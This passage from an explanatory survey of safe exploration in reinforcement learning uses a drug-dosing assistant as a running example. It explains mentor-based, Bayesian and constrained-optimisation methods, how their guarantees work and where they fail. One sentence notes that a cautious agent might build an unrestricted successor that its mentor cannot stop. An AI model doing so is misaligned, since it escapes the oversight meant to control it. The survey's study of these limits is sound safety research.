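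The share of patients the assistant asks about is roughly the square root of the regret, whatever the number of measurements, so at a regret of 1% it asks about 10% of patients. Reaching that level takes a million patients with one measurement each, but $10^{42}$ with ten, far more people than have ever lived. Real charts contain many more than ten entries, and images contain millions of pixels. These are worst-case bounds, and an actual run might need far fewer questions. But for rich inputs the theorem guarantees almost nothing, unless somebody can compress them into a few numbers that keep similar cases together.

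Answering even 100,000 questions at five minutes each would take one doctor more than four years of full-time work, and the doctor would have to answer each one before the patient's dose was due. Liaw and Plaut point out that as the number of AI systems grows, it may be impractical to give each one a human supervisor. The mentor could be another program instead, but that program would already have to be safe.

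A guarantee relative to a mentor is also only as good as the mentor. Suppose the mentor is a doctor whose choices kill one patient in 100,000. Over a million patients, the doctor's chance of killing nobody is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. An assistant that was certain to kill somebody would therefore have almost no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge this and suggest perhaps avoiding applications that have no nearly safe mentor.

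Another theorem in the paper is more useful for a fallible doctor. It applies the same bound to the difference between the assistant's total risk and the doctor's. In the example with one blood value, the doctor would cause ten expected deaths over the million patients, and the assistant would cause at most about 10.01. A hospital that already accepts the doctor's error rate could reasonably accept the assistant's, though this doesn't make the assistant safe in absolute terms.

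### When a mistake changes everything that follows

These theorems compare the assistant with the doctor on the same patients in the same condition. If an early dose damages a patient's kidneys, later comparisons assume that both are treating a patient whose kidneys are already damaged, so they leave out part of the harm.

Plaut and colleagues remove this limitation in their 2025 paper. The learner and the mentor begin in the same state and then run separately, and regret is the difference in their expected total reward. Nobody resets the learner, it may reach states from which it cannot return, and there may be infinitely many states. The paper shows that a learner in such an environment can earn nearly as much as its mentor while asking less and less often, which the earlier paper had left open. The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a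 harder one.

The reductions start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's choices well if it sees the right answer at every step. In the first reduction, the algorithm asks with probability $k/T$ at each step and learns only from those answers. It asks about $k$ questions over the $T$ steps, and its total regret is at most $T/k$ times the regret it would have over $k$ steps if it saw every answer.

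The second reduction adds the distance check. The learner follows its prediction in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones, and the total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero as the run gets longer.

The third reduction proves that the same algorithm also earns a high reward. This is surprising because a learner could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve nothing. But this learner never observes any risks, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the guarantee holds at once for every risk function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use a risk function chosen afterwards, with "risk" defined as the probability of moving to certain states. The learner's chance of being in any given set of states then stays close to the mentor's. Adding up the small differences in reward over the run gives a total regret of at most $T+1$ times the bound on added catastrophe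 risk.

The total regret and the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million steps and one input, that is about 32,000 questions and a loss of about 3% of the highest possible reward. This algorithm asks about a third as many questions as the earlier one, but its added risk of catastrophe is about 0.03, which is three times as high. With ten inputs, the learner asks at more than half of the steps and may lose more than half of the reward.

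Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure distances perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an unsolved problem. The list of candidate policies can also be enormous. For the million patients with one blood value, the 2024 algorithm could need about $10^{56}$ policies if the class has a VC dimension of 10. The 2025 paper suggests starting the learner with recorded data, so that it would not have to ask about every kind of case.

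### Learners that consider many possible worlds

A learner can keep a list of possible worlds and update its belief in each, instead of measuring distances between cases. The safety of this approach, called Bayesian learning, depends on which worlds are on the list at the start.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes that one of a finite list of hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how an advisor behaves, and there are finitely many states and actions. The advisor must be "sane", which means it never takes an action that ruins the long-term outcome, and it takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability.

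The learner picks an entry at random according to its current beliefs and starts to follow the best policy for that entry. Before each action, it checks that the advisor might take that action under every entry still on the list. Suppose that in one of three entries, the doctor never gives drug B to a patient like this one. The assistant will not give B until it has ruled that entry out, and it lets the doctor decide in the meantime. As long as the true entry is still on the list, an action that passes this check is one the real advisor might take, so it cannot ruin the outcome. Some danger remains, because the learner drops entries that look very unlikely and could drop the true one by bad luck.

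For a learner that looks about a million steps ahead, the bound gives a loss of about 3% of the best possible value and only about 32 delegated actions, ignoring some constant factors. But one of those factors is the number of entries in the list raised to the power 1.5. With 100 entries it is 1,000, which makes the bound on the loss useless at that horizon. Kosoy's learner requires a finite list, but it approaches the best possible policy with an advisor who is always safe and only occasionally right, whereas the guarantees of Plaut and colleagues stop at the mentor's level.

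*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers an infinite list of possible worlds, broad enough that the true one is almost sure to be on it. The agent takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across them. If even that value is zero, it lets the mentor decide. It also defers to the mentor at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

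Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be a dose above some amount per kilogram, and imagine a copy of the real world that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. As long as nobody has given such a dose, the evidence fits the copy exactly as well as it fits the real world. The agent cannot rule the copy out, so if $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the worlds it considers. Giving the dose is then worthless in the worst case, so the agent does something else or asks. This reverses the argument of the "Try Everything" proof in the previous section, where an untried action might have led to perfect rewards.

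If $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in the doomed copy, the theorem gives

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

With a belief of 1 in 10,000, for example, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.999999 to reach 99%. The designers don't have to anticipate $E$, as long as a reasonably fast program could detect it from the history and the next action. The mentor only has to avoid $E$, whereas the overseer in the Atari experiments had to recognise each dangerous move.

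The protection against an event ends once that event has happened, even if the mentor caused it for a good reason. If the doctor once gives a very high dose to a patient with unusual tolerance, the protection no longer covers very high doses in general. It may still cover giving such a dose to a child, if that has never happened, but this narrower event takes longer to describe. The agent will usually give less weight to the doomed copy for that event, so the designers need a higher $\beta$ to cover it.

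Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no limit on how long either takes. Despite its caution, the agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. However, the agent's list of possible worlds is so long that no computer could run it without substituting a very simple list.

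Ebtekar and Cohen's "Golden Handcuffs" agent, published in April 2026, is cautious because of its reward scale. Its list contains every world that a computer could simulate, including random ones, and it gives more belief to worlds with shorter descriptions. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, where $L$ is here a large number chosen by the designers. After a long run of good rewards, the agent is wary of anything new because the loss it considers possible is much larger than the gain.

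A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent believes that reward $-L$ will follow forever with probability $q$, its predicted value is at most

$$(1-q) - Lq = 1-(L+1)\,q$$

which reaches −1 when $q = 2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a believed chance of 1 in 500 is enough. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it. At the millionth step, this happens with a probability of 1%.

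The agent is guaranteed never to be the first to cause an event $E$ if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant. Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one does not depend on how complicated the real world is. But each extra bit in the description doubles the required $L$, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an $L$ about a million times as large. The bound on how often the agent calls for a mentor grows in proportion to $L$.

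Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how long the agent takes to become useful. It matches or beats its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, or about 10,000 out of a million, ignoring constant factors. No computer can run this agent exactly either, and it cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it won't try an excellent new treatment if no mentor would ever try it. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

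### Where the mentor's knowledge came from

Kosoy remarks that people already know how to avoid the traps in any task a person can accomplish, and that the challenge is to transfer this knowledge to the algorithm. This seems right for an established drug. A doctor knows the maximum dose, so an assistant that asks the doctor doesn't have to find it by experimenting on a patient.

But the proofs cover only harm that occurs after the learner starts. Some of the doctor's knowledge came from harmful trials. The proofs show that a learner doesn't have to repeat those trials, but they don't show whether anyone could have avoided them in the first place.

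With a new drug, the doctor may know no more than the assistant. Nobody can then check in advance that the advisor is sane or the mentor is safe, as the proofs assume. The theorems of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen would still hold if the doctor gave the first fatal dose, because they guarantee only that the agent will not be the one to give it.

### Learning with no mentor at all

Plaut and colleagues would like to see cautious learners that need no mentor. They suggest that such a learner could draw on experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has had food poisoning might take more care with food. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works roughly this way. They designed it for the model in the previous section, in which the learner either commits or abstains.

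The algorithm draws a trusted region around the textbook patient, with a radius of $\ln T$. That is 13.8 for a million steps and 20.7 for a billion. Outside the region, the learner always abstains. It divides the inside into small cubes with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$, and keeps the average reward $\hat\mu_B$ from its $k_B$ trials in each cube $B$. It keeps committing in a cube until

$$\hat\mu_B + \gamma(k_B) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

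where $\gamma(k_B)$ allows for statistical error and shrinks with more trials, $L$ is once more the limit on how fast rewards change with distance, and the last term allows for differences within the cube. Once even this generous estimate is negative, the learner abstains in that cube for good.

For patients who arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

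$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\cdot\Pr\big(\|x\| \ge \ln T\big)$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers the benefits missed outside it. Both grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per patient goes to zero. It can take a while, though. With one input, $L+\sigma^2=1$ and a million steps, the first term is about 1.9 million, while a learner that never acted would lose at most one million.

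Inside the trusted region, this learner discovers harm by trial and error. If committing in some cube gives an average reward of −1, with noise of about the same size, the proof allows more than 200 trials there in a million-step run before the learner stops (again leaving out a constant). Near the edge of the region, a single trial can bring a loss of almost 14 when $L=1$. The region also grows with the length of the run, because the algorithm spreads its losses over more steps. Liaw and Plaut describe these mistakes as bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every $T$, since a long enough run makes up for any finite loss, whereas a patient's death can't be made up for by treating more patients later.

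A stricter designer could limit the region to patients for whom the smoothness assumption still guarantees a benefit. If committing is worth at least 0.5 for the textbook patient and $L=1$, it cannot do harm on average to any patient less than 0.5 away. A learner confined to these patients would need no harmful trials, but it would never learn which other patients it could help.

Abstaining can also harm patients. Suppose the share of patients further than $r$ from the textbook case is $1/r$. In a run of a million, the assistant would abstain on about 72,000 patients without ever testing whether it could help them. In the model, each of them counts as a missed benefit of at most 1, even if some would die untreated. If a doctor takes over these cases, abstaining may well be safe, but the hospital again needs someone for 72,000 referrals.

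## Constrained optimisation and what its guarantees cover

Liaw and Plaut's model combines benefit and harm into a single reward, so enough benefit can make up for any harm. *Constrained optimisation* counts harm separately and requires it to stay below a limit while the learner maximises its reward. Some methods have been proved to almost certainly keep harm below the limit throughout training.

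### A limit on expected harm

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each action brings a cost as well as a reward. Training consists of a series of episodes, each with one or more steps. Let $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and the expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$. The learner's task is

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi) \le d$$

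where $d$ is the limit. For the dosing assistant, an episode could be the treatment of one patient, with a cost of 1 if the treatment harms the patient and 0 if it doesn't. $V_c(\pi)$ is then the probability that a patient comes to harm.

If the hospital sets the limit at 0.01 harmful events per episode, it permits an average of 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 harmful events in 100,000 episodes. The learner may well cause that many, because when riskier treatments bring more reward, the best policy within the limit is one that reaches it.

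The limit also does not control which patients come to harm. If 1% of patients have a rare allergy, a policy that kills all of them and nobody else has an expected cost of exactly 0.01. Designers can set a separate limit for each group, but only for groups they know about.

### A multiplier that rises after harm

The *Lagrangian method* puts a price on harm. The learner looks for the policy with the highest value of

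$$V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price. After each episode, the method raises $\lambda$ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it (though never below zero) if the cost was below. The designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance, because the method finds it by trial and error.

For example, let the high dose have an average benefit of 1 and harm 5% of patients, while the middle dose has an average benefit of 0.6 and harms 0.5%. The limit is 1%. To isolate the effect of the multiplier, assume that the assistant already knows these figures. It prefers the high dose as long as

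$$1 - 0.05\lambda > 0.6 - 0.005\lambda$$

which is true until $\lambda$ reaches 8.89. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes by the difference between cost and limit, it rises by 0.99 after each harmed patient and falls by 0.01 after each unharmed one. The assistant therefore can't switch to the middle dose until it has harmed at least nine people. On average the switch takes about 230 patients, of whom 11 or so come to harm, although the limit would have allowed only two.

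After that, the assistant switches back and forth between the doses, and in the long run it gives the high dose to one patient in nine, which brings the average harm to exactly 1%. If $\lambda$ changed ten times as fast, a single harmed patient would be enough to make the assistant switch, but it would return to the high dose about ten patients later. Starting $\lambda$ at a high value only delays the first high dose, because $\lambda$ tends to fall while the harm stays below the limit. A real assistant would also have to estimate the two harm rates, which takes further trials.

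*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical constrained optimisation methods meet the limit on average or in the long run but allow violations during learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that the proofs for several earlier algorithms allow the total violation to grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

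Liu and colleagues' own multiplier-based algorithm does better by starting with a tighter limit than the real one and relaxing it as the learner gathers data. This keeps the total violation below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. But its multiplier also starts at zero, and they acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the limit in early episodes. Cautious episodes can also cancel out harmful ones in their total. If the expected harm is four patients above the limit in the first year and four below it in the second, the total violation is zero.

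### Zero violation from a safe baseline

The other algorithm in Liu and colleagues' paper stays within the limit from the start, but the designers must supply a safe baseline policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $d$. The difference $d-c_0$ is the slack. In the examples below, $d$ is 0.01 and a cautious dosing schedule harms 0.4% of patients, so $c_0$ is 0.004 and the slack is 0.006.

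The learner doesn't know the rewards, the costs or how actions change the state. Before each episode, it estimates all three from its earlier episodes. It then adds a bonus to every estimated reward and a safety margin to every estimated cost:

$$\text{pessimistic cost}(s,a) = \hat{c}(s,a) + \big(1 + H|S|\big)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the average cost seen so far for action $a$ in state $s$, and $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried that action there (or 1 if it never has). $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $Z$ grows slowly with the length of the run. The bonus encourages the learner to try untried actions, as in optimistic exploration, while the margin makes it treat them as dangerous.

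At first the margins are so wide that even the baseline looks unsafe. The learner follows it anyway, because the designers have vouched for its safety. With each episode, the margins shrink for the actions that the baseline takes. Once the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$, which is 0.007 here, the learner may consider other policies. From then on, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$.

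The first departures from the baseline are small. If the assistant treats an untried dose as certain to cause harm, it can give that dose to about 0.3% of patients and the baseline dose to the rest, since

$$0.003 \times 1 + 0.997 \times 0.007 \approx 0.01$$

The paper's formula is more pessimistic than this and would allow even fewer trials. If the patients who get the new dose do well, the formula's margin shrinks and the assistant can give the dose more often. If the dose is fatal, the assistant learns this from the deaths of the patients who received it. The algorithm limits how often harmful trials happen, and the slack determines how many it allows.

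The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner uses has an expected cost of at most $d$. The proof shows that all the estimates stay within their margins with that probability. When they do, a policy's real cost is no higher than its pessimistic cost, and every policy the learner uses, apart from the baseline, has a pessimistic cost within the limit.

For a slack below 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

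$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|\,K} \;+\; \frac{H^5|S|^3|A|}{(d-c_0)^2}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Regret here is the reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Since the main term grows with the square root of $K$, a run 100 times as long loses about 10 times as much in total, or a tenth as much per episode.

Halving the slack doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The slack also affects how long the learner may have to stay with the baseline, which is bounded by a number of episodes of order $H^4|S|^3|A|/(d-c_0)^2$. With one step per episode, one kind of patient and three doses, this comes to about 83,000 patients for a slack of 0.006 and 3 million for a slack of 0.001. With ten steps, ten states and a slack of 0.006, it is more than 800 billion. These are upper bounds, and the learner could leave the baseline much sooner in a real run.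 If the baseline already uses the whole allowance, there is no room for experiments.

### What "zero violation" means here

As with Wendl and colleagues' guarantee, "zero violation" here refers to expected cost, not to individual harmful events. The learner can harm 1,000 patients in 100,000 episodes without a violation, while the baseline alone would harm about 400.

The coin toss in Li and colleagues' algorithm makes this especially clear. Their paper extends the zero-violation guarantee to learners with several goals, such as speed and energy use, and the algorithm also starts from a known safe baseline. At the beginning of each episode, it uses a weighted coin to choose between the baseline and a policy that might break the limit. In the first episode, the alternative policy picks its actions completely at random. With the figures above, the coin selects random dosing with a probability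 of 0.6%. Even if random dosing were certain to cause harm, the expected cost would be

$$0.006 \times 1 + 0.994 \times 0.004 \approx 0.01$$

The coin toss is part of the policy under the guarantee, so the episode counts as safe even when the toss results in random dosing for a patient.

A hospital could set a much lower limit $d$, such as one in 10 million, to keep the chance of any harm in 100,000 episodes below 1%. The slack can't exceed the limit, so even a perfectly harmless baseline would have a slack of one in 10 million. For three doses and one kind of patient, the bound on the baseline phase would then be about $3\times10^{14}$ episodes. Without other information about a dose, it takes about 30 million harmless trials to show with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below one in 10 million.

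Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, point out that limiting expected damage to exactly zero is the same as banning all damage, because damage can't be negative. A guarantee on expected damage would then protect every patient. But Liu and colleagues' theorem no longer applies at that limit, because it requires slack and no policy can have expected damage below zero.

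### Enlarging a known safe set

A learner can try new doses without using up any of its allowance of harm if it can infer in advance that they are safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced *SafeOpt*, an algorithm that does this by starting from a few options known to be safe and working outwards. One intended use is electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries, where some settings help patients recover and others may hurt them.

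Each option $x$ has an unknown average score $f(x)$, and the learner must never choose an option whose score is below a threshold $h$. Sui and colleagues call this "a hopeless task" without assumptions, since the learner wouldn't know where to begin. They therefore assume a *seed set* that contains at least one safe option, and a known limit $L$ on how fast the score can change. If $\ell(x)$ is a cautious estimate of the score of a safe option $x$, then another option $x'$ is also safe whenever

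$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

Suppose a drug's score is 6 at doses up to 15 mg and then falls by 1 per mg, reaching the threshold of 0 at 21 mg. The assistant knows only that 10 mg is safe and that $L=1$. If we ignore measurement noise, a score of 6 at 10 mg shows that doses up to 16 mg are safe. At 16 mg the score is 5, which extends the safe range to 21 mg. The score there is 0, so the assistant stops, having found the edge of the safe range without crossing it.

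Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates each setting's score with a margin of error. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, the algorithm tries the one with the widest margin. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every setting it tries has an average score above the threshold, and that it eventually finds nearly the best setting it can safely reach. This covers only the average response to a setting, so a single patient could still respond badly to one that counts as safe.

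The safe set also can't grow across a gap. If the drug's score rose above the threshold again at 40 mg, the assistant would never find out, because it would have to test harmful doses first. Sui and colleagues show that this limit applies to any algorithm with the same information and limited accuracy. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes an algorithm that avoids the problem but needs a seed set that meets stronger conditions.

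The value of $L$ matters as much as the seed set. If the designers had set it to 0.5 per mg, the first calculation would have classified doses up to 22 mg as safe, and the assistant could have given a harmful dose on its second trial. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) changes SafeOpt so that it doesn't need $L$, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants also omit it. These variants use only the Gaussian process to determine which options are safe, so an error in that model can be as dangerous as a wrong value of $L$. The method in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) still starts from a safe seed and a limit on how fast the functions can change.

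### Being able to return

SafeOpt assumes that one choice doesn't affect the next. But a robot that moves through the world can reach a place that is harmless in itself but has no safe way out. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore require that if the learner is recalled at an unpredictable moment, some policy can return it to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. They compare this to a novice flying a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough that switching it off would land it safely.

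A list of safe states and actions can't replace this requirement, because the same action may be part of both a safe plan and an unsafe one. For example, one dose of a drug that builds up in the body may be harmless, while ten in a row are fatal.

Moldovan and Abbeel also ask for a single return policy that works across the possible worlds, weighted by the learner's beliefs. A different way back in each world isn't enough, because the learner doesn't know which world it is in. Suppose the only antidotes to a poison were two unlabelled drugs like those in the Heaven or Hell example. One of them would cure the patient, but giving the poison would still be unsafe because the learner wouldn't know which one to use.

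Checking this condition exactly can take impractically long because the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that they can check efficiently. Any exploration policy that meets the stricter condition also meets the original, but the stricter condition may exclude some policies that meet the original. The original condition itself depends on the learner's initial beliefs about how the world works. If those beliefs leave out the possibility of a crash, the learner can't take it into account.

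This requirement is well suited to preventing damage that the learner can't undo, but it doesn't necessarily protect other people. A helicopter that injures a bystander and then lands safely at home still meets the requirement, unless the designers included the bystander's health in the state.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the return requirement with SafeOpt's outward expansion. Its learner visits a state only if it has inferred that the state is safe, can reach it safely, and can return from it to the previous safe set. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) does the same for systems with more complicated motion, and proves that exploration finishes in finite time.

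### Learning without a safe start

If a learner has no baseline, no safe set and no model of the world, some harm is unavoidable, but the total can still be finite. Castellano and colleagues give their learner only a damage signal, which is 1 if an action has just caused harm and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the learner keeps trying the available actions and permanently drops each one the first time it causes damage, so it never drops a perfectly safe action.

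If action $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$, the learner tries it $1/\mu_a$ times on average before the first damage. The expected number of times it ever takes an unsafe action is therefore at most

$$\sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

however long the run. If two of ten doses are unsafe and each kills one patient in a hundred, the assistant will give them about 200 times in total. Since it drops each dose after the first death, at most two patients can die. This is far better than an allowance of 1,000 harmful events, but the assistant still learns about each deadly dose by killing someone. Castellano and colleagues say plainly that unsafe events during training are unavoidable with their approach.

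The rule is also too strict for most of medicine. Almost every drug harms somebody eventually, so a hospital that followed the rule would eventually stop using almost all of them. The paper also has a version that tolerates a low rate of harm and drops an action only when a statistical test shows that its rate is too high. If the limit is 1% and the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly dropping a dose with a harm rate of 0.5% or less, the bound on the expected number of trials is about 1,540 for each unsafe dose. At a harm rate just above the limit, that many trials would harm about 15 patients.

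Castellano and colleagues also treat tasks with several steps, where an action can be harmless in itself but lead to a state in which every option is dangerous. Their algorithm marks an action as unsafe if the action has caused damage or has led to a state where all the actions are already marked. The learner can therefore reject some actions before they cause harm themselves. However, the theorem assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state. This is possible in a simulator but not on a hospital ward, where the learner has to treat the patients who arrive.

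When no safe policy is known, Li and colleagues' learner builds its own baseline. It first goes through an estimation phase, in which one part of the algorithm picks policies and another increases the weight of whichever limits those policies have been breaking. The phase ends once the average costs so far are far enough below the limits to rule out luck. The baseline then picks at random from the policies used during that phase. Some of those policies may have been harmful, but their costs are within the limits on average.

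After the estimation phase, every policy is safe in the paper's sense, with high probability. During the phase, the paper guarantees only that the total violation stays below a constant, the length of the phase multiplied by the highest possible cost per episode, which is the total if every patient in the phase came to harm. With one kind of patient, three doses, a single limit and a best achievable slack of 0.006, the phase could last for about 110,000 patients, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The real total would probably be much lower, but no theorem in the paper guarantees a total of zero without a known safe policy.

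### The cost function and the starting point

All of these methods need someone to define harm and measure it correctly. In Liu and colleagues' model, the learner observes a cost after every step, and the observation is right on average. If a hospital records only deaths within a day of treatment, a drug that destroys patients' kidneys over five years has a recorded cost of zero. The zero-violation theorem still holds, because it covers only the recorded cost. Delays are a problem even if the hospital eventually records the harm. In Castellano and colleagues' model, the bound on the number of trials grows in proportion to the delay.

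Some learners use sensors to recognise harm. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the learner can recognise every unsafe state within a certain number of steps, as a robot in an office can detect obstacles nearby. The learner then has to learn only how likely its actions are to lead to those states. This assumption is reasonable for walls and staircases, but the dosing assistant can't use a sensor to detect that an untested dose is fatal.

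The learner also needs a safe baseline to start from. Li and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could start with a simple controller that obeys strict speed limits and prioritises avoiding collisions. If the designers know that a baseline is safe but not how safe, the learner can estimate how much harm it does by using it repeatedly. This can take a very long time when the slack is small. For a single limit, a slack of 0.006, a planned run of 10 million patients and 99% confidence, their bound on the measuring phase is about 4.9 million patients. Over that many patients, a baseline that harms 0.4% of them would harm almost 20,000.

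For an established drug, a hospital can take the baseline from its own practice and estimate the cost from its records. For a new drug, the only dose known to be safe may be zero. SafeOpt could start there, but the size of the first nonzero dose would depend on $L$, which someone would have to choose before any patient had taken the drug.

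## Experiments in simulated environments

The guarantees of constrained optimisation depend on a safe starting point, a correct limit or an accurate measure of harm. Experiments can show how learners behave when some of these are missing or only roughly right. Researchers have run many learning methods in video games and on simulated robots, where the deaths, crashes and catastrophes are not real, and counted how often each learner broke a safety rule during training.

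### Learning to fear after the first deaths

Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that a deep Q-network, a standard learner of the time, did not reliably remember catastrophes it had already experienced, which is a lesser goal than avoiding the first one. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

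In the simplest game, a player stands on a hill and moves left or right each turn. Standing higher earns more reward, but a player who goes too far right falls off and dies. The solution is to pick a point near the top, then move right when below it and left when above it. The network soon learned this policy almost perfectly, but as training continued, it kept switching between this policy and one that always moved right. The rate of falls settled at a constant level.

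Lipton and colleagues attribute the repeated falls to forgetting. Once the policy is good, falls almost disappear from the training data, so nothing stops the network's estimates for the edge of the hill from drifting. The player then falls again, which temporarily corrects the estimates. They ask readers to imagine a self-driving car that must occasionally hit a few pedestrians to remember that this is bad. The learner of Castellano and colleagues permanently stops using each deadly dose after one death, but a network that forgets might need another death each time its estimates drift.

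Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The first network then trains towards the target

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the network's estimate of future reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from two stored lists. Catastrophes therefore still supply half of its examples, even when they have become very rare.

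In the hill environment, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, a plain network typically caused 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. Some learners with a fear model caused only a few hundred and then survived for millions of steps. Others did badly because their fear model detected the danger only about five moves before the pole fell, too late to recover. In the Atari game Seaquest, learners with and without a fear model died at similar rates, but those with one scored more points. They seem to have died less at first and later traded more deaths for a higher score.

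The fear model starts with no examples of danger and gets its first one from a catastrophe that the learner has just caused. Lipton and colleagues compare the method to a parent who scolds a child for running with a knife, so that the child learns without stabbing anyone. This makes the method sound safer than it is, because nobody warns the fear model in advance. Researchers now often call a network that predicts later failure in this way a *safety critic*. A critic already trained on another learner's catastrophes could give warnings from the first step, but the other learner would have to cause those catastrophes first.

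### A layer that corrects each action

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) aimed to prevent any violation of safety limits during learning. They designed their method for physical systems such as data centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits. A *safety layer* between the learner and the environment predicts how each proposed action will affect these readings. If a prediction exceeds the limit, the layer changes the action as little as possible to stay within it.

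For one reading $c$ and one action $a$, the prediction is

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)\,a$$

where $g(s)$ is the effect of one unit of the action in state $s$, as estimated by a small neural network. Suppose a patient's blood contains 6 units of a drug, the limit is 10, and each milligram adds 0.5. If the assistant proposes 12 mg, the layer predicts a level of 12 and cuts the dose to 8 mg, which brings the level to exactly 10. If each milligram really adds 0.8, the corrected dose brings it to 12.4, and the layer has approved an overdose.

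The layer's safety therefore depends on the data used to train $g$. Dalal and colleagues collected these data before the main training by letting a learner act at random for 1,000 episodes per task. Each episode ended when time ran out or when the learner violated a limit. They describe the recorded runs as always within operating limits because of this rule, but a run that ends with a violation includes that violation. They don't report how many runs ended this way, but some very probably did, since the learner moved at random in a bounded space. Their reported count of zero violations starts after this phase.

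In the real world, the operator of a data centre can set a temperature cap well below the point of damage and let a cautious backup controller take over whenever the system reaches the cap. Random actions then reduce efficiency somewhat but break nothing. This works if the operator knows where damage begins and already has a safe controller. A hospital giving a new drug may not know the toxic level or how to bring a patient safely back below it.

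Less exploratory data may not be enough to train a safety layer. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each practice episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse. They concluded that the data had to be exploratory. Hospital records might have the same weakness, since doctors rarely vary doses at random.

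After pre-training, they tested the layer on four tasks. In two, the learner kept a ball near a moving target, on a line or in a cube. In the other two, it steered a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. They ran each task ten times and followed every training episode with an evaluation episode in which they counted violations. They found none in any run with the safety layer. They also tried penalising the learner for coming near the boundary, with six widths for the penalty zone. A substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation at every width.

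The safety layer also made learning faster. On the spaceship tasks, only the learners with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing and restarting. For these tasks at least, learners did not need to experience violations in the main training to perform well.

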